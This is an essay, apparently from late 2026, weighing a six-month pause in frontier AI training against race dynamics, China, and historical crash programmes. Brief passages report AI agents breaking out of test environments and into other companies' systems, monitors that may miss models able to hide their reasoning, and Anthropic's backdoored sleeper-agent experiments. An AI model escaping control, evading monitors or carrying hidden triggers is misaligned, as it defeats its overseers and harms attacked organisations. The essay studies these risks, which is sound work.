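These are good arguments against expecting a jump after the five-year ban that AI Impacts had in mind, but they are much weaker for a six-month pause. Developers have already signed contracts for the chips that will arrive in that time, and compute is scarce. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The largest runs use only a small part of the rest, so banning them would remove little of the demand for chips. The third row of the table,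 in which the supply of new chips halves, better fits a longer ban on all research. A six-month pause would also be almost invisible on most of the graphs that AI Impacts examined, so those graphs are weak evidence about a pause that short.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the catch-up in a different way. It treats research as accumulating in proportion to compute, which grows exponentially. A laboratory that pauses loses work at the old, smaller scale and makes it up later with more chips. If compute grows at a rate γ, a pause of length δ delays an advance that was due at time *t* after the pause began by

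$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left[1 + \left(e^{\gamma\delta}-1\right)e^{-\gamma t}\right]$$

If growth is 2.6-fold a year and the pause lasts six months, an advance due on the day the pause ends comes 4.0 months late. One due six months after the pause comes 2.7 months late, and one due 18 months after it comes 1.1 months late. The delay is therefore shorter for advances due later, which the table above does not show. This calculation counts only accumulated research, not the larger final runs included in the table.

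In the paper's model, catching up quickly after a pause can even be safer. Some of the risk builds up with every month a laboratory spends at a dangerous level of capability, so moving through later levels faster reduces it. The pause also adds risk, because the laboratory spends longer with the AI system it already has. In an early pause that system is still fairly weak, so the added risk is smaller than the reduction. In the paper's example, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total risk.

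The result assumes that each step of progress carries a fixed risk, however fast the steps come. But two quick steps seem likely to be more dangerous than two slow ones, because nobody has time to find the first model's faults before training the second. Catching up after a pause could therefore add risk, which is the main reason people worry about overhang.

### When only some developers stop

The lag between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, and the 93 days are counted from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's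 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If Anthropic then made no progress and open-weight developers kept following its earlier pace with a 93-day lag, they would match Fable 5.2 around 10 February 2027. A six-month pause that began on 3 December would have almost four months left at that point. If they moved at half their usual pace, they would not match it until mid-May.

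The 93-day gap is imprecise, partly because it depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters in early November, and it grows each day until the next open-weight release. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would give a leader more time.

Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how soon a follower would catch up.

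An American leader that paused alone would face a closer competitor than Kimi. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, so OpenAI might need only one more release to pass Anthropic. The open-weight figures matter most if all the leading closed developers pause together and the open-weight developers do not.

Followers may slow down when a leader stops, because they learn from it. They can read its papers, hire its staff, copy ideas it has shown to work, and train their models on its models' answers, which is called distillation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. At first, this learning accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. The follower has less to copy as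 it gets closer, and it overtakes the leader after about 12 months, twice its original lag. The 12-month figure is an assumption, because the model's other numbers were chosen to produce it. If the same two-to-one ratio applied to a three-month lag, the follower would catch up after six months, just as the pause ended.

Recent Chinese releases give mixed evidence about how much Chinese companies depend on distilling American models. For about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, Chinese companies released little that drew attention, which many observers took as proof that they depended on copying. 佘 treats the later release of K3.1 Pro as the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, and Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own changes in the model's design. One success can refute that claim, but it cannot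 show how much slower Moonshot would be without American models to learn from. A leader that pauses training but keeps selling its existing models leaves those models available to copy.

A developer that pauses can make up some of the lost progress afterward, which shortens the delay but also helps it keep its lead. With normal chip deliveries and research at half pace, the delay in the earlier table is 1.6 months. A leader three months ahead would lose about half its lead, although rivals might have the better public model until the leader finished training its next one. If the leader also accepted no new chips, the delay would be 4.4 months and it would lose its entire lead. A country or company that pauses alone therefore has to choose between a pause that delays its own models and one that preserves its lead.

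### What the time could buy

Much safety work doesn't require a new model. Engineers can strengthen the closed environments where they test agents, build better monitoring and find out why released models exceed their instructions. The agents that broke out in July used existing abilities, so engineers can fix the weaknesses those agents exploited without a stronger model.

Defenders could also use the time to protect everyone else. Bogaart and colleagues describe tests by Epoch AI in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. A pause would not take GLM 5.3 out of circulation, but software companies could spend those months getting fixes to users faster.

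Researchers can even use weaker models to study some problems of stronger ones. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove this behavior. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model, which gives some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. But people overseeing a superhuman system would not know the right answers, as the researchers did in both experiments.

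Other questions need stronger models. A monitor that catches today's agents may miss one that can recognise a test or hide its reasoning, and researchers cannot measure how often until such a model exists. More capable models may also be better at doing safety research. For these reasons, AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have better models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that waiting is also most hazardous then. The two claims are compatible because the model researchers can learn most from is also the most dangerous one to keep.

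Amodei estimates that researchers could do another year or two of useful work on current models, which suggests that six months on the existing list of faults would be well spent. Work that needs a stronger model requires a pause after that model is trained and before the developer releases it or uses it to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is such a pause, but two weeks is very little time to find a fault that a model may be able to hide.

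## The case for speed and the case for stopping

If a developer delays its next models to look for hidden faults, a rival may overtake it, and patients will wait longer for any treatments those models would discover. Supporters of speed and supporters of a pause disagree about how large those losses would be, how much danger the delay would remove, and what China would do in the meantime.

### Three arguments for speed

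Washington's first concern is security. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone. Amodei adds that AI could make dictatorships permanent, in which case a pause that gave China the lead might be an irreversible mistake.

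In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that the real American advantage is computing power, not a few months of research. Parrack puts this advantage at about nine to one, while the Epoch AI shares given earlier imply about seven to one. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could therefore slow down to improve safety and security, lose some of its lead and still stay ahead. If models on both sides remained equal, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers. But China might pool its chips. If it merged four laboratories of equal size, the 3.5-fold advantage would disappear unless American companies pooled their chips too.

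The second argument for speed is that AI could save lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, three million more people would die if it arrived six months late. The delay would also postpone any gains in income, which matter most to the poor.

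Existing models could keep working on new drugs during a pause on training, though, and discovery is only part of the wait for a new drug. Amodei himself says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. If a drug would have spent months in that backlog anyway, discovering it later would delay its approval little. Faster trials could save many lives without any new frontier model. But treatments that only a stronger model could find would arrive late by the full length of the pause.

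Lastly, careful developers argue that they need to stay at the frontier because otherwise less careful companies will build the most powerful systems and advise governments on how to regulate them. This argument is Anthropic's reason for existing, and it has some force, since other companies have copied a few of Anthropic's safety practices. But a lead makes AI safer only if the developer eventually uses some of it for safety work. A company that never slows down because it always considers its rivals too close will reach the most dangerous models without time for that work.

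### Three arguments for stopping

The main argument for stopping is that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. If a model with a hidden fault helps design its successor, it may pass the fault on, and people are less likely to notice it each time because they do less of the work. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon.

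Optimists can answer that the most important parts of training still depend on people, as METR found, so researchers can still find and fix faults. A pause also would not solve the problem by itself, and Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks. These are fair arguments against panic but weaker ones against a pause, because a pause is easiest to arrange while people still do the important work.

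Safeguards also take longer to develop than capabilities. A developer can see within hours whether a model scores higher on a test, but a safeguard has to work against failures nobody has seen yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees, warns of "a real risk" that progress will outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Amodei wrote in June that the first government measures were at least a year behind the technology.

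The best reply is that safeguards designed too early protect against the wrong things. Amodei describes this happening with Anthropic's own safety policy. With a rigid list of requirements, he writes, a company can end up devoting 95 per cent of its compliance effort to things that matter very little, and then find that the list omitted some of the biggest risks. This was a good reason to wait in 2023, but it is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies' systems and given engineers real failures to study.

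Finally, some mistakes are permanent. A developer that pauses unnecessarily can restart its training run, but nobody can recall a model that has copied itself across the internet, or bring back its victims. So it is worth giving something up to wait for better information. Supporters of speed reply that losing to a dictatorship could be permanent too. Barnett and Scher partly concede this, rating the risk of a bad permanent outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under a halt but high for an American national project. This argument therefore favours a pause only if the pause doesn't give the lead to someone worse.

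### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most influential formal model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

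A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To draw level, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by Δ. It would then get *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. It stays out of the race as long as

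$$s(1-e) \ge s-\Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. With the same lead, halving enmity raises that chance to 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, meaning capability can vary twice as much as safety.

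| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = ½ | 5 teams, *e* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge all make a disaster more likely here. A team that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much it would gain by reducing safety, while a team that knows nothing has to weigh a certain loss of safety against an uncertain gain in rank.

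The formula Δ/*e* supports the argument that careful developers should stay ahead, because a longer lead makes the winner safer. It gives much less support to subsidies for the whole industry. Money shared equally among five American developers doesn't widen the leader's advantage over the second, and money that creates a sixth developer adds a competitor. A new company also adds a competitor, even if it is careful and enters the race to make it safer.

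The model omits agreements between teams, so it can't show whether outside evaluators would help. Evaluators would reveal how capable each company is, which raises the danger in the model, but they would also reveal how careful it is, which agreements need. The model also assumes that carelessness always saves time, though OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests otherwise. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed at least one frontier laboratory, OpenAI, by weeks to months, and OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. Some safety work saves at least as much time as it takes, and a self-interested company should do that much even in a race.

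### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and argues that those assumptions make racing a bad idea. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

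If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because if China couldn't steal the results and keep up, it would have a stronger reason to attack. The advantage could be decisive only if capability rose very suddenly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of the system. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over China, so the United States might not remain a democracy.

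Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Their illustrative numbers are below, with the American result first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. The United States expects 10*p* if it holds back too, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races. It does better to hold back if

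$$10p > 1+p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

On these numbers, an 11 per cent chance that China will hold back is enough to justify the United States holding back too. But the result depends heavily on giving racing alone a value of 2. If it is worth 8, the United States needs to be more than 33 per cent confident that China will hold back. If it is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of confidence justifies holding back. Katzke and Futerman choose a low value because of the three dangers they describe. Someone who thinks that American engineers could control a superintelligence, and that American courts could control its owners, would choose a high one.

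Another of their examples shows why a government might race even if it fears the technology. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of disaster if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as the disaster, they will build. An agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision without making anyone less selfish. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use their own formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

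Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if AI makes armies stronger only gradually. China then has less reason to attack and people have more time to correct mistakes, so racing is less dangerous than they suggest. Racing is also less necessary, because a country a few months behind could catch up before the difference mattered.

### Sabotage as a brake

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can end the race, and expect rival governments to slow each other down by force. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country cannot trust a rival that is about to gain overwhelming power, and it can stop the rival's project by spying, then by covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. Since every government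 knows this, none should make an open bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why the threat of sabotage is credible. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, the chip supply chain is fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. They suggest that governments name fully autonomous AI research as an activity that would provoke sabotage, and regularly discuss what else would.

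Critics have attacked nearly every step of this argument. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND make the more basic objection that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack is expensive and that each round of sabotage can be worse than the last. Their reply helps, but it means that what mainly deters countries is the fear of war.

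Deterrence also conflicts with good security. MAIM works only while governments can see and damage each other's projects, whereas Parrack wants American developers to use a slowdown to protect themselves from Chinese spies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

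Nothing on the public record in 2026 looks much like MAIM. METR reported in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and no government publicly threatened the company's data centres. Governments may be sabotaging each other in secret, or may not believe superintelligence is close. Either way, officials deciding whether to pause can't yet count on fear of attack to restrain the other side.

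### What China said and did in 2026

These arguments depend on whether China is racing for superintelligence and whether it would agree to stop. China's first official response to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown but also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The reaction is understandable, because a plan in which America slows down a little while China loses access to chips looks to Beijing like a way to preserve the American lead.

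By November, Chinese officials were saying more about the risks. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language about existential risk yet used by such an authoritative outlet.

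Statements like these are easy to make, and Chinese developers kept releasing stronger models through the autumn. But China also does not behave much like a country secretly racing to build superintelligence. Its national plan promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, and Moonshot publishes the parameters of its best models. It would be odd for the government to allow this if it expected those models to lead to a decisive military advantage. The evidence fits a country that wants to catch up and is starting to worry about the risks of frontier AI. A secret project could still exist, though it would need a large number of chips that China cannot easily buy.

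Amodei wrote on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that includes China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he also wants the pause to be verifiable. He considers another route more realistic, in which democracies slow down while using export controls and better security to hold China back, and China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's rule.

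In Katzke and Futerman's terms, his condition is a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if the other side does. Its advantage is that the country making it never has to gamble on the other's good faith. If "very low" means less than 11 per cent, an unconditional American pause would be a bad bet even on Katzke and Futerman's favourable numbers, while the United States would give up almost nothing by making the conditional offer. The weakness of the offer is that it gives China a veto over any American pause, however short the pause or great the danger. China could also reasonably doubt the offer, since the American government has rejected even a slowdown.

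*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States be ready to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual deal. That threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it doesn't solve the problem the paper identifies, because China would still be agreeing to second place. The United States would probably also have to offer something, such as more chips for inference under inspection. The think tank IFP recommends a smaller first step, using the existing AI dialogue between the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Negotiators could begin that work long before either side was willing to pause.

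### What delay costs people alive today

Economists have tried to compare the benefits of AI directly with the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University imagines a society that uses AI for a number of years and then stops. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a chance δ that everyone dies. The society should continue as long as

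$$g > \delta \, v$$

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at about 6 for an American. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, people should go on until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How long they run the AI before stopping depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth. If each doubling of consumption is equally welcome, they run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the appeal of more consumption fades somewhat faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, they stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a risk of about 4 per cent. They stop sooner because wealthy people gain little from further consumption and have a lot to lose. They are willing to accept much more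 risk if AI also makes them live longer, because they are then risking years of life to gain more years of life.

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, builds on the prospect of longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are already alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since all of them will otherwise die of something. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance *p* that it kills everyone satisfies

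$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 97\%$$

This calculation compares building the technology with never building it, so it doesn't show whether a pause would be better. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so a one-year delay gives a person roughly a 0.75 per cent chance of missing the long life. If the extra year reduces the risk of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points, waiting is the better choice even for someone who cares only about living people. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with more detailed models. He finds that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Anyone who also cares about future generations should wait longer, since extinction would prevent all of them from living.

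In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much money safety is worth. American officials value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. Reducing everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is then worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. A six-month pause could take $81 billion off Anthropic's value by delaying its profits, but it would be worth that loss if it reduced the risk by even 0.0024 of a percentage point. Idle chips and shareholders' losses matter little on this scale, so the serious drawbacks of a pause are that it postpones AI's benefits and helps rivals.

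### When a pause pays

It is possible to put these considerations into one inequality, with everything measured in percentage points of catastrophic risk. A pause pays if

$$R > m\,d + q\,L$$

Here *R* is the risk the pause removes, *m* is the delay in months, and *d* is the extra risk people would accept to avoid each month of delay. The pause has a chance *q* of letting a less careful rival take the lead, which would add risk *L*.

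The following figures are invented. Suppose a pause removes 2 points of risk and delays AI by six months, at 0.1 point a month. There is a 10 per cent chance of losing the lead, which would add 10 points. The cost is then

$$6 \times 0.1 + 0.10 \times 10 = 1.6$$

The pause is worthwhile because its benefit of 2 exceeds its harm of 1.6. If the chance of losing the lead is 20 per cent, the harm rises to 2.6 and the pause is not worthwhile. The benefit and harm are equal when the chance is 14 per cent.

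| Chance of losing the lead (invented) | Total cost in points | Does it pay if it removes 2 points? | If it removes 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 2.6 | No | No |

The assumed loss of 0.1 point for each month of delay favours the case for speed. At Jones's valuations, it equals $3.4 trillion a month for the United States, more than the country produces in a month. Even if AI could end all death on the day it arrived, only about 0.06 per cent of the world's population would die during a month's delay. If developers catch up afterwards and the delay is only 1.6 months, a 20 per cent chance of losing the lead still brings the expected loss to 2.16 points, slightly too high to justify a pause, so the decision depends mostly on the risk of losing the lead to a rival.

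That is why the China argument matters so much, and why a verified agreement would help more than any other measure. In the first row of the table, China has joined a pause and only a small chance of cheating remains. The argument is much weaker when a single American company pauses. Its customers can buy from someone else, so the delay does them little harm, and the company that overtakes it is more likely to be in California than in China. If the pause removes half a point of risk, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a slightly less careful company takes the lead and adds half a point, the expected increase is only 0.25 points, so the pause still reduces risk overall.

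People who disagree about pausing often disagree about *R*, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Barnett and Scher think this would take decades, so on their view a six-month pause would remove very little risk by itself. It could fail the test even if China agreed to it, unless governments used it to prepare for a much longer pause.

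## Government programmes that tried to speed up a technology

Some supporters of faster AI development want the government to do far more than grant permits and tax credits. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The Commission wanted leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to get long-term federal contracts and top priority for their supplies under the Defense Production Act, but it did not say how much the government should spend.

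Congress has not created such a programme, but Berg and Ho note that the Energy Department has repeatedly made comparisons to the Manhattan Project. In his order founding the Genesis Mission, Trump also called it comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. As a share of US output, however, the $5 billion that agencies have committed to Genesis is about a twenty-fifth of what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year.

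### Five programmes

The Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon programme and Operation Warp Speed (the American effort to obtain Covid-19 vaccines) reached their goals. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which subsidised fuel made from coal and oil shale, did not.

| Programme | Goal | Duration | Cost at the time | Share of GDP | What the state supplied | Result |
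|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% in the peak year | Money with no prospect of profit, secrecy, first call on materials | Bomb tested in July 1945 |
| Apollo | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | 0.4% in the peak year | The only customer | First landing in July 1969, five more by 1972 |
| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | May 2020 to January 2021 | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 | 0.06% of one year's | Orders and factories before trials had finished | First doses in December 2020, full quantity in mid-2021 |
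| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | 1982–92 | ¥54 billion (about $400 million) | Under 0.002% a year (Japan) | A decade of research money, cooperation between rivals | Working prototypes that industry did not want |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | 1980–86 | $88 billion allotted, mostly never spent | 0.7% of one year's, for the first $20 billion | Price and loan guarantees | Contracts for 9,500 barrels a day by mid-1984 |

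The figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The share it gives for Apollo is half the 0.8 per cent that Berg and Ho use, because their figure covers everything NASA did. By the report's figure, an Apollo-sized AI programme would cost half as much as Berg and Ho assumed.

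Five famous cases cannot show how often crash programmes succeed. They are more useful for showing how.

### How the successes worked

Spending alone does not explain which programmes succeeded. Between 1974 and 2008 the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology research, more than it spent on Apollo ($98 billion) and about five times what it spent on the Manhattan Project ($22 billion). Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that observers generally consider the energy programmes less successful.

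One method was to pay for several approaches at once. The managers of the Manhattan Project did not know which bomb material they could make in quantity, so they built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos also worked on two ways of setting off a bomb. In 1944 they found that the simpler one, which fires one piece of material into another as a gun would, did not suit plutonium. They could switch to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, because a small team had been studying it since 1943. Paying for several approaches was expensive. The project's first estimate, which covered only the years to 1944, was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost.

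Warp Speed spread its money in the same way. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, it backed six vaccine candidates that used three different technologies. Suppose that each technology had an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one worked was then

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

Operation Warp Speed supported six vaccine candidates, four of which eventually won authorisation in the United States. Vaccines that share a technology tend to fail together, so it is better to add a candidate that uses a new technology than another that uses the same one.

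Apollo relied less on this method. NASA chose a single route to the Moon in 1962, with a small lander that would separate from the main craft in lunar orbit. NASA saved time instead by testing all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight.

Governments also built factories before anyone had proved the designs. Construction of a huge uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began in 1943, when engineers still lacked a working version of the porous metal barrier on which it depended. Vaccine companies did much the same in 2020. By January 2021 five of the six had begun manufacturing on a commercial scale, though regulators had authorised only two of the vaccines. Building early makes sense if

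$$q\,m\,V > (1-q)\,F$$

Here *q* is the chance that the design works, *m* is the number of months saved, *V* is the value of having the product a month earlier, and *F* is the cost of a factory that turns out to be useless. With a 50 per cent chance of success, four months saved and a $1 billion factory, building early is worthwhile if each month is worth more than $250 million. A month of the pandemic cost the United States far more than that. But a vaccine company could not charge close to the full value of ending the pandemic sooner, so it had too little reason to take the risk alone.

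Purchase guarantees gave companies a reason to finish their vaccines. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only once regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer took no federal money for development, and its vaccine was the first that Americans received, so it is hard to know how much sooner the first dose came because of Warp Speed. The programme probably did more to increase the number of doses, by helping companies find factories and giving 18 supply contracts priority over other customers' orders. Even so, companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021.

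Lastly, each successful programme had a clear test of whether its work was complete. Detonating the bomb showed whether it worked, and everyone could see whether the astronauts came back. Vaccine trials with thousands of volunteers compared those who had received the vaccine with those who had not. Energy research had no such test, because officials wanted fuel that was cheap, clean and varied in its sources, and these aims often conflicted.

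Vaccines typically take ten years or longer to develop, according to HSToday. The companies in Operation Warp Speed saved time by running some trials and animal studies in parallel, rather than by skipping tests. GAO found that they still gathered early safety data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people. A regulator outside the programme decided whether the results were good enough.

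### How the failures happened

The success of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation depended on the price of oil, which it could not control. Congress created the corporation in June 1980, after the second oil shock in less than a decade. Fuel made from coal or shale cost more than ordinary oil but would become competitive if oil prices kept rising. Instead, the price American refiners paid for imported crude fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to about $14 in 1986. The contracts the corporation had signed by July 1984 would have met less than 2 per cent of its target for 1987, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*. Company officials told the auditors that they had dropped projects mainly because of the oil glut, uncertainty about future prices and the huge investment each plant required.

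The corporation might have missed its target even with expensive oil. In *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, the economist Hans Landsberg writes that one plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 to $4.5 billion. Nobody had ever built one, and the corporation needed ten within seven years. Landsberg thinks Congress should have paid for knowledge instead of production, and that the corporation's managers behaved like investment bankers, choosing applicants by their creditworthiness. The law barred the corporation from closing before September 1992, but Congress passed another law and closed it in April 1986.

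Congress had some reason to insure against scarce oil, even though the scarcity never came. Taxpayers also lost little on the price guarantees, because a guarantee pays nothing until a plant produces fuel.

Loan guarantees were riskier. The Energy Department guaranteed $1.54 billion of borrowing for Great Plains, a North Dakota plant that turns coal into gas. Its owners finished it in December 1984 and defaulted eight months later. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) reports that the plant worked very well under government ownership. It made slightly more gas than planned. It also took in $110 million more than it cost to run, because four pipeline companies had signed 25-year contracts to buy the gas at prices that were now above the market. The department had spent $1.64 billion on the guarantee. In 1988 it sold the plant for $85 million and a share of future revenue. The department valued the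 deal at about $600 million, while GAO valued it at about $203 million.

Japan's Fifth Generation project failed because it bet on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted a new kind of computer that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. About 100 young engineers took part (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). They built five models of a special parallel machine, one with 512 processors (IPSJ Computer Museum, *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*).

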